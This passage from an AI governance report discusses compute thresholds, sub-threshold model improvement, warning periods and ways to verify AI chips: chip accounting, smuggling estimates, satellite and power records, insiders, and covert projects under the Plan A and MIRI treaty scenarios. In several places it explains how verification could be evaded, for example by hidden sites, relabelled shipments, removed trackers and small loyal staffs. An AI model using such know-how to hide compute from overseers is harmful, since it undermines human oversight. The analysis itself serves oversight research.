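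The unreported share of compute may even shrink as costs fall, since spending by OpenAI and Anthropic has been growing faster than the world's computing capacity. A government that tracked only this share could conclude that it was missing less, even as hundreds of developers gained abilities that only a few had until recently.

### More models above the threshold, and better ones below it

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. It first projected the largest training run from trends in investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It then assumed that the training compute of other models would be distributed below that maximum roughly as it had been since 2010. A conservative scenario, in which investment levels off, gave 10 models by 2027 and 61 by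 2030, while an aggressive one gave 80 and 528.

Epoch AI's public list of large models stops in mid-2025, when it had one or two above 10^26 FLOP, so there is no direct way to check the 2027 forecast. Indirect evidence suggests a lower count. In the median forecast, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. Grok-3 took about 4.6×10^26 FLOP in early 2025, so at that rate the largest run would now take about 7×10^27. David Sacks, however, puts leading models at about 10^27, and most of this year's Claude models took less than 10^26. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities improved over about a year without much growth in training compute. The true count is probably closer to the conservative scenario's 10 than to 30, although Sacks's figure is rough and few developers publish their training compute.

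These forecasts also leave out many of the models that matter for the blind spot. They cover only publicly known models that meet Epoch AI's notability criteria, and they count R1 and V3 as one model. Coverage is worst far below the frontier. At the time of the forecast, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, but it classed only 156 of them as notable.

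A fixed threshold will cover more models each year even if growth is slower than Epoch AI expected, because chips keep getting cheaper and budgets are rising. The best model a developer can train just below the threshold will also keep improving. If methods improve sixfold a year, then two years from now a run just under 10^26 FLOP will produce a model as good as one that would take 3.6×10^27 FLOP with today's methods. That model would be better than any current one if Sacks's figure for the largest runs is right. California would not require a transparency report from its developer.

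Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either handle many qualifying models or raise their thresholds over time. One way to raise a threshold is to tie it to the frontier, for example by requiring reports on any run that uses more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. In the median forecast, only about 11 notable models released in 2030 would be that large, so a small office could read every report. But the threshold would rise quickly, because the compute used for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

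A government that wanted to track a particular dangerous capability would instead have to lower its threshold by the same factor as methods improve. The table compares the three rules after two years, assuming that methods improve sixfold a year, compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year, and the largest run today uses 10^27 FLOP. All three rules start with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | Threshold after two years | Rent for a run at the threshold | Compute that the best unreported model would need with today's methods |
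|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^26 FLOP | $63 million | 3.6×10^27 FLOP |
| A tenth of the largest run | 2.5×10^27 FLOP | $1.6 billion | 9×10^28 FLOP |
| Falling with the cost of one capability | 2.8×10^24 FLOP | $1.7 million | 10^26 FLOP |

The frontier rule keeps the lag between unreported developers and the leaders constant. A developer just below the threshold, with methods as good as the leader's, would be about eight months behind. The rule does not limit the absolute capability of unreported models. The falling rule does, but after two years it would apply to anyone with $1.7 million to spend on rented chips, and after three years to anyone with about $200,000. No government could realistically oversee that many developers through notices and audits.

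The EU AI Act allows the Commission to amend the 10^25 threshold as methods and hardware improve, so Europe could adopt any of the three options. For a government that has to estimate what goes unreported, the least bad choice seems to be a fixed threshold combined with a power to designate smaller models that do well in tests. But officials can only designate a smaller model if they know it exists.

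OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed measuring pretraining loss, which records how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who considers this better than measuring compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. An efficiently trained model would have a low loss even if its training took few operations. But Kaplan points out that the measure does not reflect the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn much of their skill at science and coding. Only someone who has the model can measure its loss, so the proposal would improve known developers' reports but would not help find unknown developers.

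### Why the largest developers tend to get there first

Pilz and colleagues offer a reason to worry less about falling costs. They distinguish an access effect, in which a given level of performance becomes cheaper, from a performance effect, in which a given budget buys better performance. The same improvement in chips or methods causes both, so a small company can train a model as good as last year's best while the largest developer can train one better than any before.

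They illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with a particular new capability, such as finding serious security flaws. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to do so first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor can train much more capable models. If large investors file reports, a government will learn of most of the dangerous capabilities before unreported developers have them.

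The length of this warning depends on how much less a follower spends. Suppose the leader spends r times as much on training as the follower, and neither changes its budget. The follower then matches the leader's present model after:

t = ln(r) ÷ ln(hardware rate × efficiency rate)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would take 13 months to match today's leading model if methods improve sixfold a year, or 18 months if they improve threefold. One with a hundredth of the budget would take 25 or 37 months. The largest developers keep raising their spending, so the leader will be further ahead by the time a follower matches today's model, though the follower will take just as long to match it.

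Pilz and colleagues acknowledge exceptions to this argument. Some dangerous abilities may not need a large general-purpose model. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth or less of what GPT-3 needed, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. Such a tool could appear first in a small laboratory that has no duty to report. Followers can also catch up completely where there is little left to improve, as happened with software that reads handwritten digits.

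Governments must also see what the largest developers are doing. A secret state project with a few percent of the world's compute could reach a capability at about the same time as the leading companies. Even inside the reporting system, a new capability might first appear in a model below the threshold. backslashN raises a related problem with Plan A, a proposal that would let developers safely publish their methods because monitors would watch every computing cluster large enough to use them. If some frontier models already need less than 10^26 FLOP, many more clusters are large enough than the plan assumed.

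### Secret methods, longer thinking and automated research

The simple version of the argument assumes that every developer has equally good methods, but developers don't always publish theirs. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019 but published almost nothing about these for GPT-4 in 2023. When methods are kept secret, they spread through leaks, employees who change jobs and rivals who make the same discovery. Secrecy slows followers down, which gives governments more warning as long as the leaders report. If the discovery came from a company or state laboratory outside the reporting system, secrecy would give governments less warning.

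Small developers may also gain less from public methods. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3×10^16 FLOP. If many improvements work better at larger scale, the average rate overstates how quickly a firm with 500 chips can catch up. These experiments were tiny by current standards, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds at 10^25 FLOP.

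Better training data is the other main explanation for the rapid gains. Leading developers seem to pay for data that a small firm could not afford, since the data company Surge AI had revenue of over $1 billion. But a follower can get good data cheaply by distilling a stronger model. Distillation probably shortens the warning more than secrecy lengthens it. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind the closed frontier, whereas on budgets alone even a follower with a tenth of the leader's spending should be at least a year behind.

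Compute used at run time raises a model's performance without adding to its training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that capabilities began to improve faster at about the time developers started letting models reason at length and relying more on reinforcement learning. These changes came within a few months of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. One index, based on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, which suggests that some of the recent gains depend on giving a model plenty of time and tools.

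At first this favours the largest developers, who can afford to run a model for hours on a single problem. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. If that continues, the advantage may not last long. The Firefox attacks that cost roughly $1,000 each with GLM-5.3 would cost $100 to $200 a year later, and no report on training compute would reflect the change.

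AI systems also now help to develop their successors. According to Globaia's summary of work by the research group METR, METR would not be surprised if AI progress had sped up by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 by October 2026. It attributes about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. Most of this came from models assisting human researchers. The models could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training.

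If methods that had been improving sixfold a year began to improve 1.4 times as fast, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP would need 10^25 after 11 months instead of 15. If they improved three times as fast, it would take five months. The effect on the warning depends on who has the AI models that can do research. A developer that keeps its best model for its own use will pull ahead of everyone else, while one that sells access will also speed up its followers, including those that file no reports.

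Some researchers expect that once AI research is automated, each generation of models will improve the next one faster. Epoch AI considers this plausible but uncertain. Estimates of how strongly extra research effort improves methods range from too low to high enough for progress to keep accelerating. Experiments also need compute, and if the most valuable methods only work well at large scale, a shortage of chips would slow even a very large team of automated researchers. The shortage would slow small developers most, so this acceleration would be more likely to start in one of the largest laboratories.

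### How long the warning lasts

The warning period starts when a leading developer first has a capability and ends when a developer that files no report can use it. Its length depends mainly on how the capability spreads.

| How an unreported developer gets the capability | Length of the warning | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Trains its own model on a hundredth of the leader's budget | 25 to 37 months | Projection |
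| Trains its own model on a tenth of the leader's budget | 13 to 18 months | Projection |
| Downloads or modifies an open-weight model | About 4 months | Epoch AI's measured gap |
| Steals the leader's weights | None | By definition |

For general capabilities, a government should plan on a gap of about four months, because the fastest legal route sets the limit. The gap starts when a closed model is publicly released, so a government that received reports on unreleased models would have longer. The projections apply when nobody publishes or distils a model with the capability. They could also apply if leading developers agreed to withhold the weights of models that passed certain danger tests, but Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so an agreement without them would achieve little.

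Delays in testing and reporting can use up much of the four months. Pilz and colleagues warn that a developer may not notice a dangerous capability until after releasing the model to customers. California's summaries of internal risks can be three months apart, so one could arrive with only a month left. Europe gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission of a large model. A similar deadline for reporting a dangerous capability after discovering it would leave most of the four months.

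The time is most useful where a defender with a better model can act first. In computer security, the leading developer could let software makers use its model to find and repair flaws before others could exploit them with weaker models. Four months is enough to fix a browser, but hospitals and water companies often take longer to install updates.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against, because even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments use the time to control what an attacker would need besides the model, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and restricting laboratory equipment. Passing a law on either would normally take well over four months, so governments would have to prepare these controls before the first warning.

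The leading developers could also pause to give everyone more time. But Pilz and colleagues point out that costs would keep falling during a pause, so more and more developers could train the dangerous model. If methods became six times more efficient each year, a capability that had needed 29,000 H100s for 100 days would need about 800 after two years, and the pause would then have to cover every organisation with that many chips.

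## Checking the estimate against chips, power, images and insiders

Most of the figures for the four groups start from something a developer chose to publish, such as a model or an announcement. A developer that publishes nothing still needs chips, electricity, buildings and staff. Others know about these, including chipmakers, utilities, planning officials and former employees, and their evidence can test the estimate. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief describes outside checks of this kind as necessary because self-reporting cannot replace them.

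### Chips made minus chips located

Chip accounting is a subtraction:

chips to explain = chips made − chips retired − chips located

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, whereas a covert data centre may be hard to detect, and distributed training can split a training run across many small sites. A verifier would first locate every chip, either through owners' declarations and inspections or by monitoring the factories, and then keep monitoring each one.

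Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, if governments let them in. Later, they could check a chip's location by having it exchange signed messages with servers in known places. No message travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would mean the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could reply from a different device, so Scher and Thiergart expect this method to need better chip security.

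If inspectors located 98.5 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, and owners had retired none, 300,000 would still be missing. A single actor could use those to perform about 10^27 operations in 100 days, as many as David Sacks attributes to the leading models, but only if it held all of them.

| Owners of the missing chips | Chips each | Operations each could perform in 100 days |
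|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 10^27 |
| 10 | 30,000 | 10^26 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 10^25 |
| 600 | 500 | 1.7×10^24 |

The number of missing chips therefore sets an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden project, but it is a poor estimate of the actual size because some of those chips would be broken, in storage or with firms that keep poor records. Several owners could pool their chips through low-communication training, though this would be less efficient and each extra owner would add someone who might reveal the project.

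The result of the subtraction also depends heavily on the number of chips made worldwide. That total is estimated mostly from sellers' revenue and estimated prices, and a 5 percent error would be a million chips, more than three times the remainder in this example. To account for 98.5 percent of chips, a government would need the manufacturers' own lists, with a serial number for each chip.

Chip accounting can be applied to a single firm, such as the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. According to Bloomberg figures quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 chips unaccounted for, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Journalists suspect many went to China, but nobody had proved it when Epoch AI published its estimate in April.

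### How many chips smugglers have moved

American export controls are a test of how well a government can track chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved many there.

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. They extrapolated from cases that journalists had reported and searched three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, although the sellers' figures were patchy. Sellers told reporters that they used foreign shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys.

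Epoch AI estimated in two ways how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. First, its researchers added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Half of these come from one case, in which US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The researchers then discounted doubtful allegations and scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each probably handled and added an allowance for buyers who avoid such sellers, which gave 700,000.

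The table compares their combined result with CNAS's estimate and one from the newsletter ChinaTalk. All figures are medians in H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | Uses CNAS's estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

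The three estimates agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI adapted CNAS's method for the Chinese end of the trade. The weakest input is the proportion of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI's central guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China also obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents through legal imports and its own production. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.9 million, close to a tenth of world sales, which would be 2 million. China's estimated share of world compute therefore probably already includes the smuggled chips, and adding them would count them twice. At the top of Epoch AI's range, China would have about 2.8 million, or 14 percent of the world total. The compute outside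 a system of the United States, the EU and their close allies would then rise from about 17 percent to at most 21 percent.

Smugglers thus seem to have moved about 3 percent of the world's AI compute past export controls. Those controls had little enforcement. Grunewald and Fist found that the responsible US agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Exporters also had little reason to investigate their customers, since they face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. A well-funded system with China's cooperation should lose fewer chips. But a government that secretly wanted to keep some could do things that private smugglers cannot, such as issuing false customs papers.

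### What satellites and electricity records can show

Epoch AI maps AI data centres from public evidence. Its researchers start with news, company announcements and free, low-resolution satellite images, which show land clearing and new roofs. They then buy sharper images and look for cooling equipment outside the buildings, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A warehouse or factory rarely has all three. Planning documents often give the exact address and the generators' capacity, and thermal images from drones can help show when a site starts operating.

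The cooling equipment gives an estimate of the site's size, because computers turn almost all their electricity into heat. The researchers count the cooling units, work out from the fans and dimensions how much heat each can remove, and calculate:

power for computing = capacity of each unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, which gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit document listed almost exactly the same capacity. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An estimate can be far off if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts,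 which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

Dividing the power by the amount each chip needs gives the number of chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts. Epoch AI's figures imply 145 megawatts, which the table uses.

| H100s at the site | Power | Operations in 100 days | Would satellite images find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 23 kilowatts | 5.5×10^22 | No |
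| 2,900 | 4 megawatts | 10^25 | Very unlikely |
| 29,000 | 42 megawatts | 10^26 | Only if someone knew where to look |
| 100,000 | 145 megawatts | 3.5×10^26 | Probably, unless the cooling is out of sight |

Epoch AI's database now covers 46 percent of world AI compute (90 percent range 30 to 79 percent), up from about 15 percent in November 2025. Much of the rest belongs to well-known companies, because the database mostly covers the United States and generally leaves out sites that opened before 2024. Governments also have better satellites than the public. But Epoch AI warns that many sites of less than 100 megawatts are missing and could add up to significant compute. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 69,000 H100s, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in six weeks. Satellite images can therefore miss sites large enough for a training run that crosses every compute threshold now in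 law.

Some larger sites are hard to recognise too. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, but can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Even a good image rarely shows whose models run at a site, because cloud companies and AI developers often keep their arrangements secret.

Utilities know how much power their large customers use, even at sites that satellite analysts have missed. Their records are most useful for sites of tens of megawatts or more. Below that, an AI site's demand looks much like a factory's, and a run of 10^25 FLOP uses only about as much power as 3,500 American homes. A developer could also do without a utility by building its own power plant, although Epoch AI expects almost every such site to connect to the grid eventually.

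Local approval records can reveal plans even in a country that discloses little about its computing. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai had approved 39 data centres meant to hold more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, including about 80,500 at one state-owned site. The approvals are evidence that the builders wanted the chips, but they do not prove that they obtained them.

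### Shipping records, inspectors and insiders

Shipping records can reveal transfers far too small to detect in overhead images. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, roughly the price of 500 H100s, or ten per shipment. Five hundred chips would be less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate. Such records are good evidence of smugglers' routes and the companies involved, but not of the total volume.

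American agents have also hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI chips, according to an August 2025 article in The Citizen. A tracker can lead investigators to a site they did not know about, but two resellers in China said they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers.

Inspectors can count individual chips at a declared site, so they can check even a small site if they know its address. They also need to find out what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a second kind of accounting, in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work and inspectors verify it, for example by re-running part of the work in a facility that both sides trust. The unverified chip-hours must then be too few for a prohibited training run. If inspectors verified 95 percent of the chip-hours at a site with 100,000 H100s, the other 5 percent would still allow 1.7×10^25 FLOP in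 100 days, which is above Europe's threshold. Building a facility that rival governments both trust would also be difficult.

Employees may know things that no image or shipping record contains, such as what a model can do and why the project is secret. The chance that one of them exposes it depends on how many people know:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − q)^(N × t)

Here N is the number of people who know, t is the number of years and q is each person's chance of telling an outsider in a given year. If q is 0.1 percent, a secret that 50 people share has about a 10 percent chance of coming out within two years. The chance is 45 percent with 300 people and over 99 percent with 3,000. This value of q is only an illustration, and the formula assumes that each person decides independently. Iraq kept a nuclear programme with thousands of staff secret for about nine years, so q can be much lower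 in a state that punishes informants harshly.

Rewards and legal protection could encourage more insiders to come forward. Grunewald and Fist propose paying people who report chip smuggling, modelled on a US programme for securities fraud that has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. In April 2025, senators introduced a bill to create such a scheme. Rewards would work best for exposing companies and smugglers with staff or suppliers in open countries, and least well for exposing a foreign military project.

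### Six layers of verification

Each of these methods has a gap, so the usual advice is to combine them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say a verifier must confirm that AI chips are used as their owners declare and that there are no significant undeclared uses, whether at known data centres, at hidden ones or across large scattered collections of chips. They propose six layers of evidence for this.

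| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps traces of its work for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices show whether the declared work adds up to the expected total | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
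| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted communications | Other countries may be unable to check the findings |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements to these layers, which they consider more robust. Their scheme covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so it is not meant to find someone fine-tuning a model on 16 chips.

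Combining methods helps because a violator who defeats one may still be caught by another. Suppose each method has an even chance of missing a hidden project. If the methods fail independently, three of them will all miss it one time in eight, and six will one time in 64. But if the same trick defeats all six, using six is no better than using one.

The six layers that Baker and colleagues call "largely independent" are probably less independent than that for hidden sites. Three depend heavily on people, so a small, loyal staff would weaken all three at once. Network taps and sensors record nothing at a data centre that nobody has found, though they can still help by showing that the known data centres did not do the secret work. Finding the hidden site would depend mainly on tracking chips and on intelligence from people.

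Some layers are also closer to ready than others. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews with relatively little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the chip-based layers until researchers make substantial progress.

### How small must the remainder be?

Governments will not locate every chip, so each has to decide how many missing chips it can accept. If 1.5 percent are missing, that hardly matters for estimating the unreported share of world compute, because the uncertainty about China's share is larger. But if one organisation held all the missing chips, it could be running a frontier project.

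In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them into data centres that each side can audit. Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and customer records lead to the others. A secret project with the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to become decisively dangerous.

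The scenario's supplement on covert projects estimates that if China competently diverted chips for a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A reader quotes this 80 percent interval in a comment on AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. Alexander's 1.5 percent lies just above it, so it is a pessimistic figure rather than a central one. One branch of the scenario assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the world's 200 million at the start of 2029.

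The acceptable amount depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would make a runaway acceleration in AI research six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds at other scales, then:

slowdown = (leader's compute ÷ hidden compute)^0.78

Parrack's comparison of American and Chinese laboratories implied an exponent closer to 0.5. The table applies both exponents to a hidden project competing with OpenAI, which had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

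| Hidden chips with one owner | Share of the 20 million sold | Slowdown, exponent 0.78 | Slowdown, exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 1.5% | 4 times | 2.4 times |
| 90,000 | 0.45% | 10 times | 4.4 times |
| 17,000 | 0.09% | 37 times | 10 times |

By AI Futures Project's estimate, inspectors would have to locate about 99.5 percent of all chips (99.9 percent under the square-root rule) to keep a hidden project ten times slower than OpenAI. Both figures assume the worst case, in which one actor has every missing chip. Current evidence is far less precise than that, since Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips alone spans 1.3 million chips, or 6.5 percent of all chips sold.

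Plan A's covert project has only about a thirtieth of the compute that a leading laboratory had before the deal, so it is in a weaker position than the first row suggests. It would work about 14 times more slowly with the higher exponent and five or six times more slowly with the lower one. The claim that a hidden project would need over a decade therefore depends a good deal on an uncertain exponent. AI Futures Project says that it is substantially uncertain about covert projects and that many of its team had different intuitions.

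Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's system could not work without trust, because each side would still have to trust the other's initial declaration of its chips, the inspectors and the monitoring hardware. The initial declaration is especially relevant to chip accounting, because a chip left off it might never be noticed as missing later.

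Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* focuses more on the chips that inspectors can see. Under Plan A, software progress pauses from about 2030 while the world's compute grows roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. A hidden project's share of the total would shrink, but if the deal collapsed, governments could use the huge legal stock of chips for the research they had agreed to avoid. AI Futures Project accepts that limiting compute instead would be easier to enforce.

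A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's announcement argues that researchers could still discover and publish a method so efficient that a dangerous AI would run on modest hardware. Plan A tries to slow the development of such methods, but if it failed, even a very small amount of unaccounted-for hardware would be too much.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI leaves much less room for hidden compute. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances in AI, and owners would have to register any cluster with more than 16 H100s or their equivalent. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, the level at which the treaty prohibits training. But if methods improved sixfold a year, then after two years the same chips could match the capability of such a run in about 50 days, which helps explain why the treaty would also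 restrict research into better methods.

The low threshold would be a huge task to administer. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $350,000 to $480,000 at 2025 prices, which many companies and universities can afford. The 300,000 missing chips in the earlier example could form 18,750 clusters of 16, none of them visible from space. Inspections could also expose commercial secrets, and the limits would impose costs on industry and financial markets. The treaty's drafters accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence more dangerous.

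*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers the objection that chip registration under Plan A would lead to general surveillance of computers. It replies that AI chips cost far more than a phone or laptop, and that wiring together hundreds of ordinary chips works poorly because of delays and limited memory. The same reply applies to the MIRI treaty.

A halt would also make each hidden chip more valuable. A secret project with 100,000 chips would do little to close the gap with legal laboratories that have millions, but it could overtake them if they had stopped. But governments worried enough to sign such a treaty might be less tempted to cheat, and would probably devote more of their intelligence services to catching others.

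Chip accounting can do little about stolen models under either plan. AI Futures Project lists the prevention of weight theft and the limits of distillation among its open questions. The few processors needed to run a stolen model might not have to be registered under the MIRI treaty.
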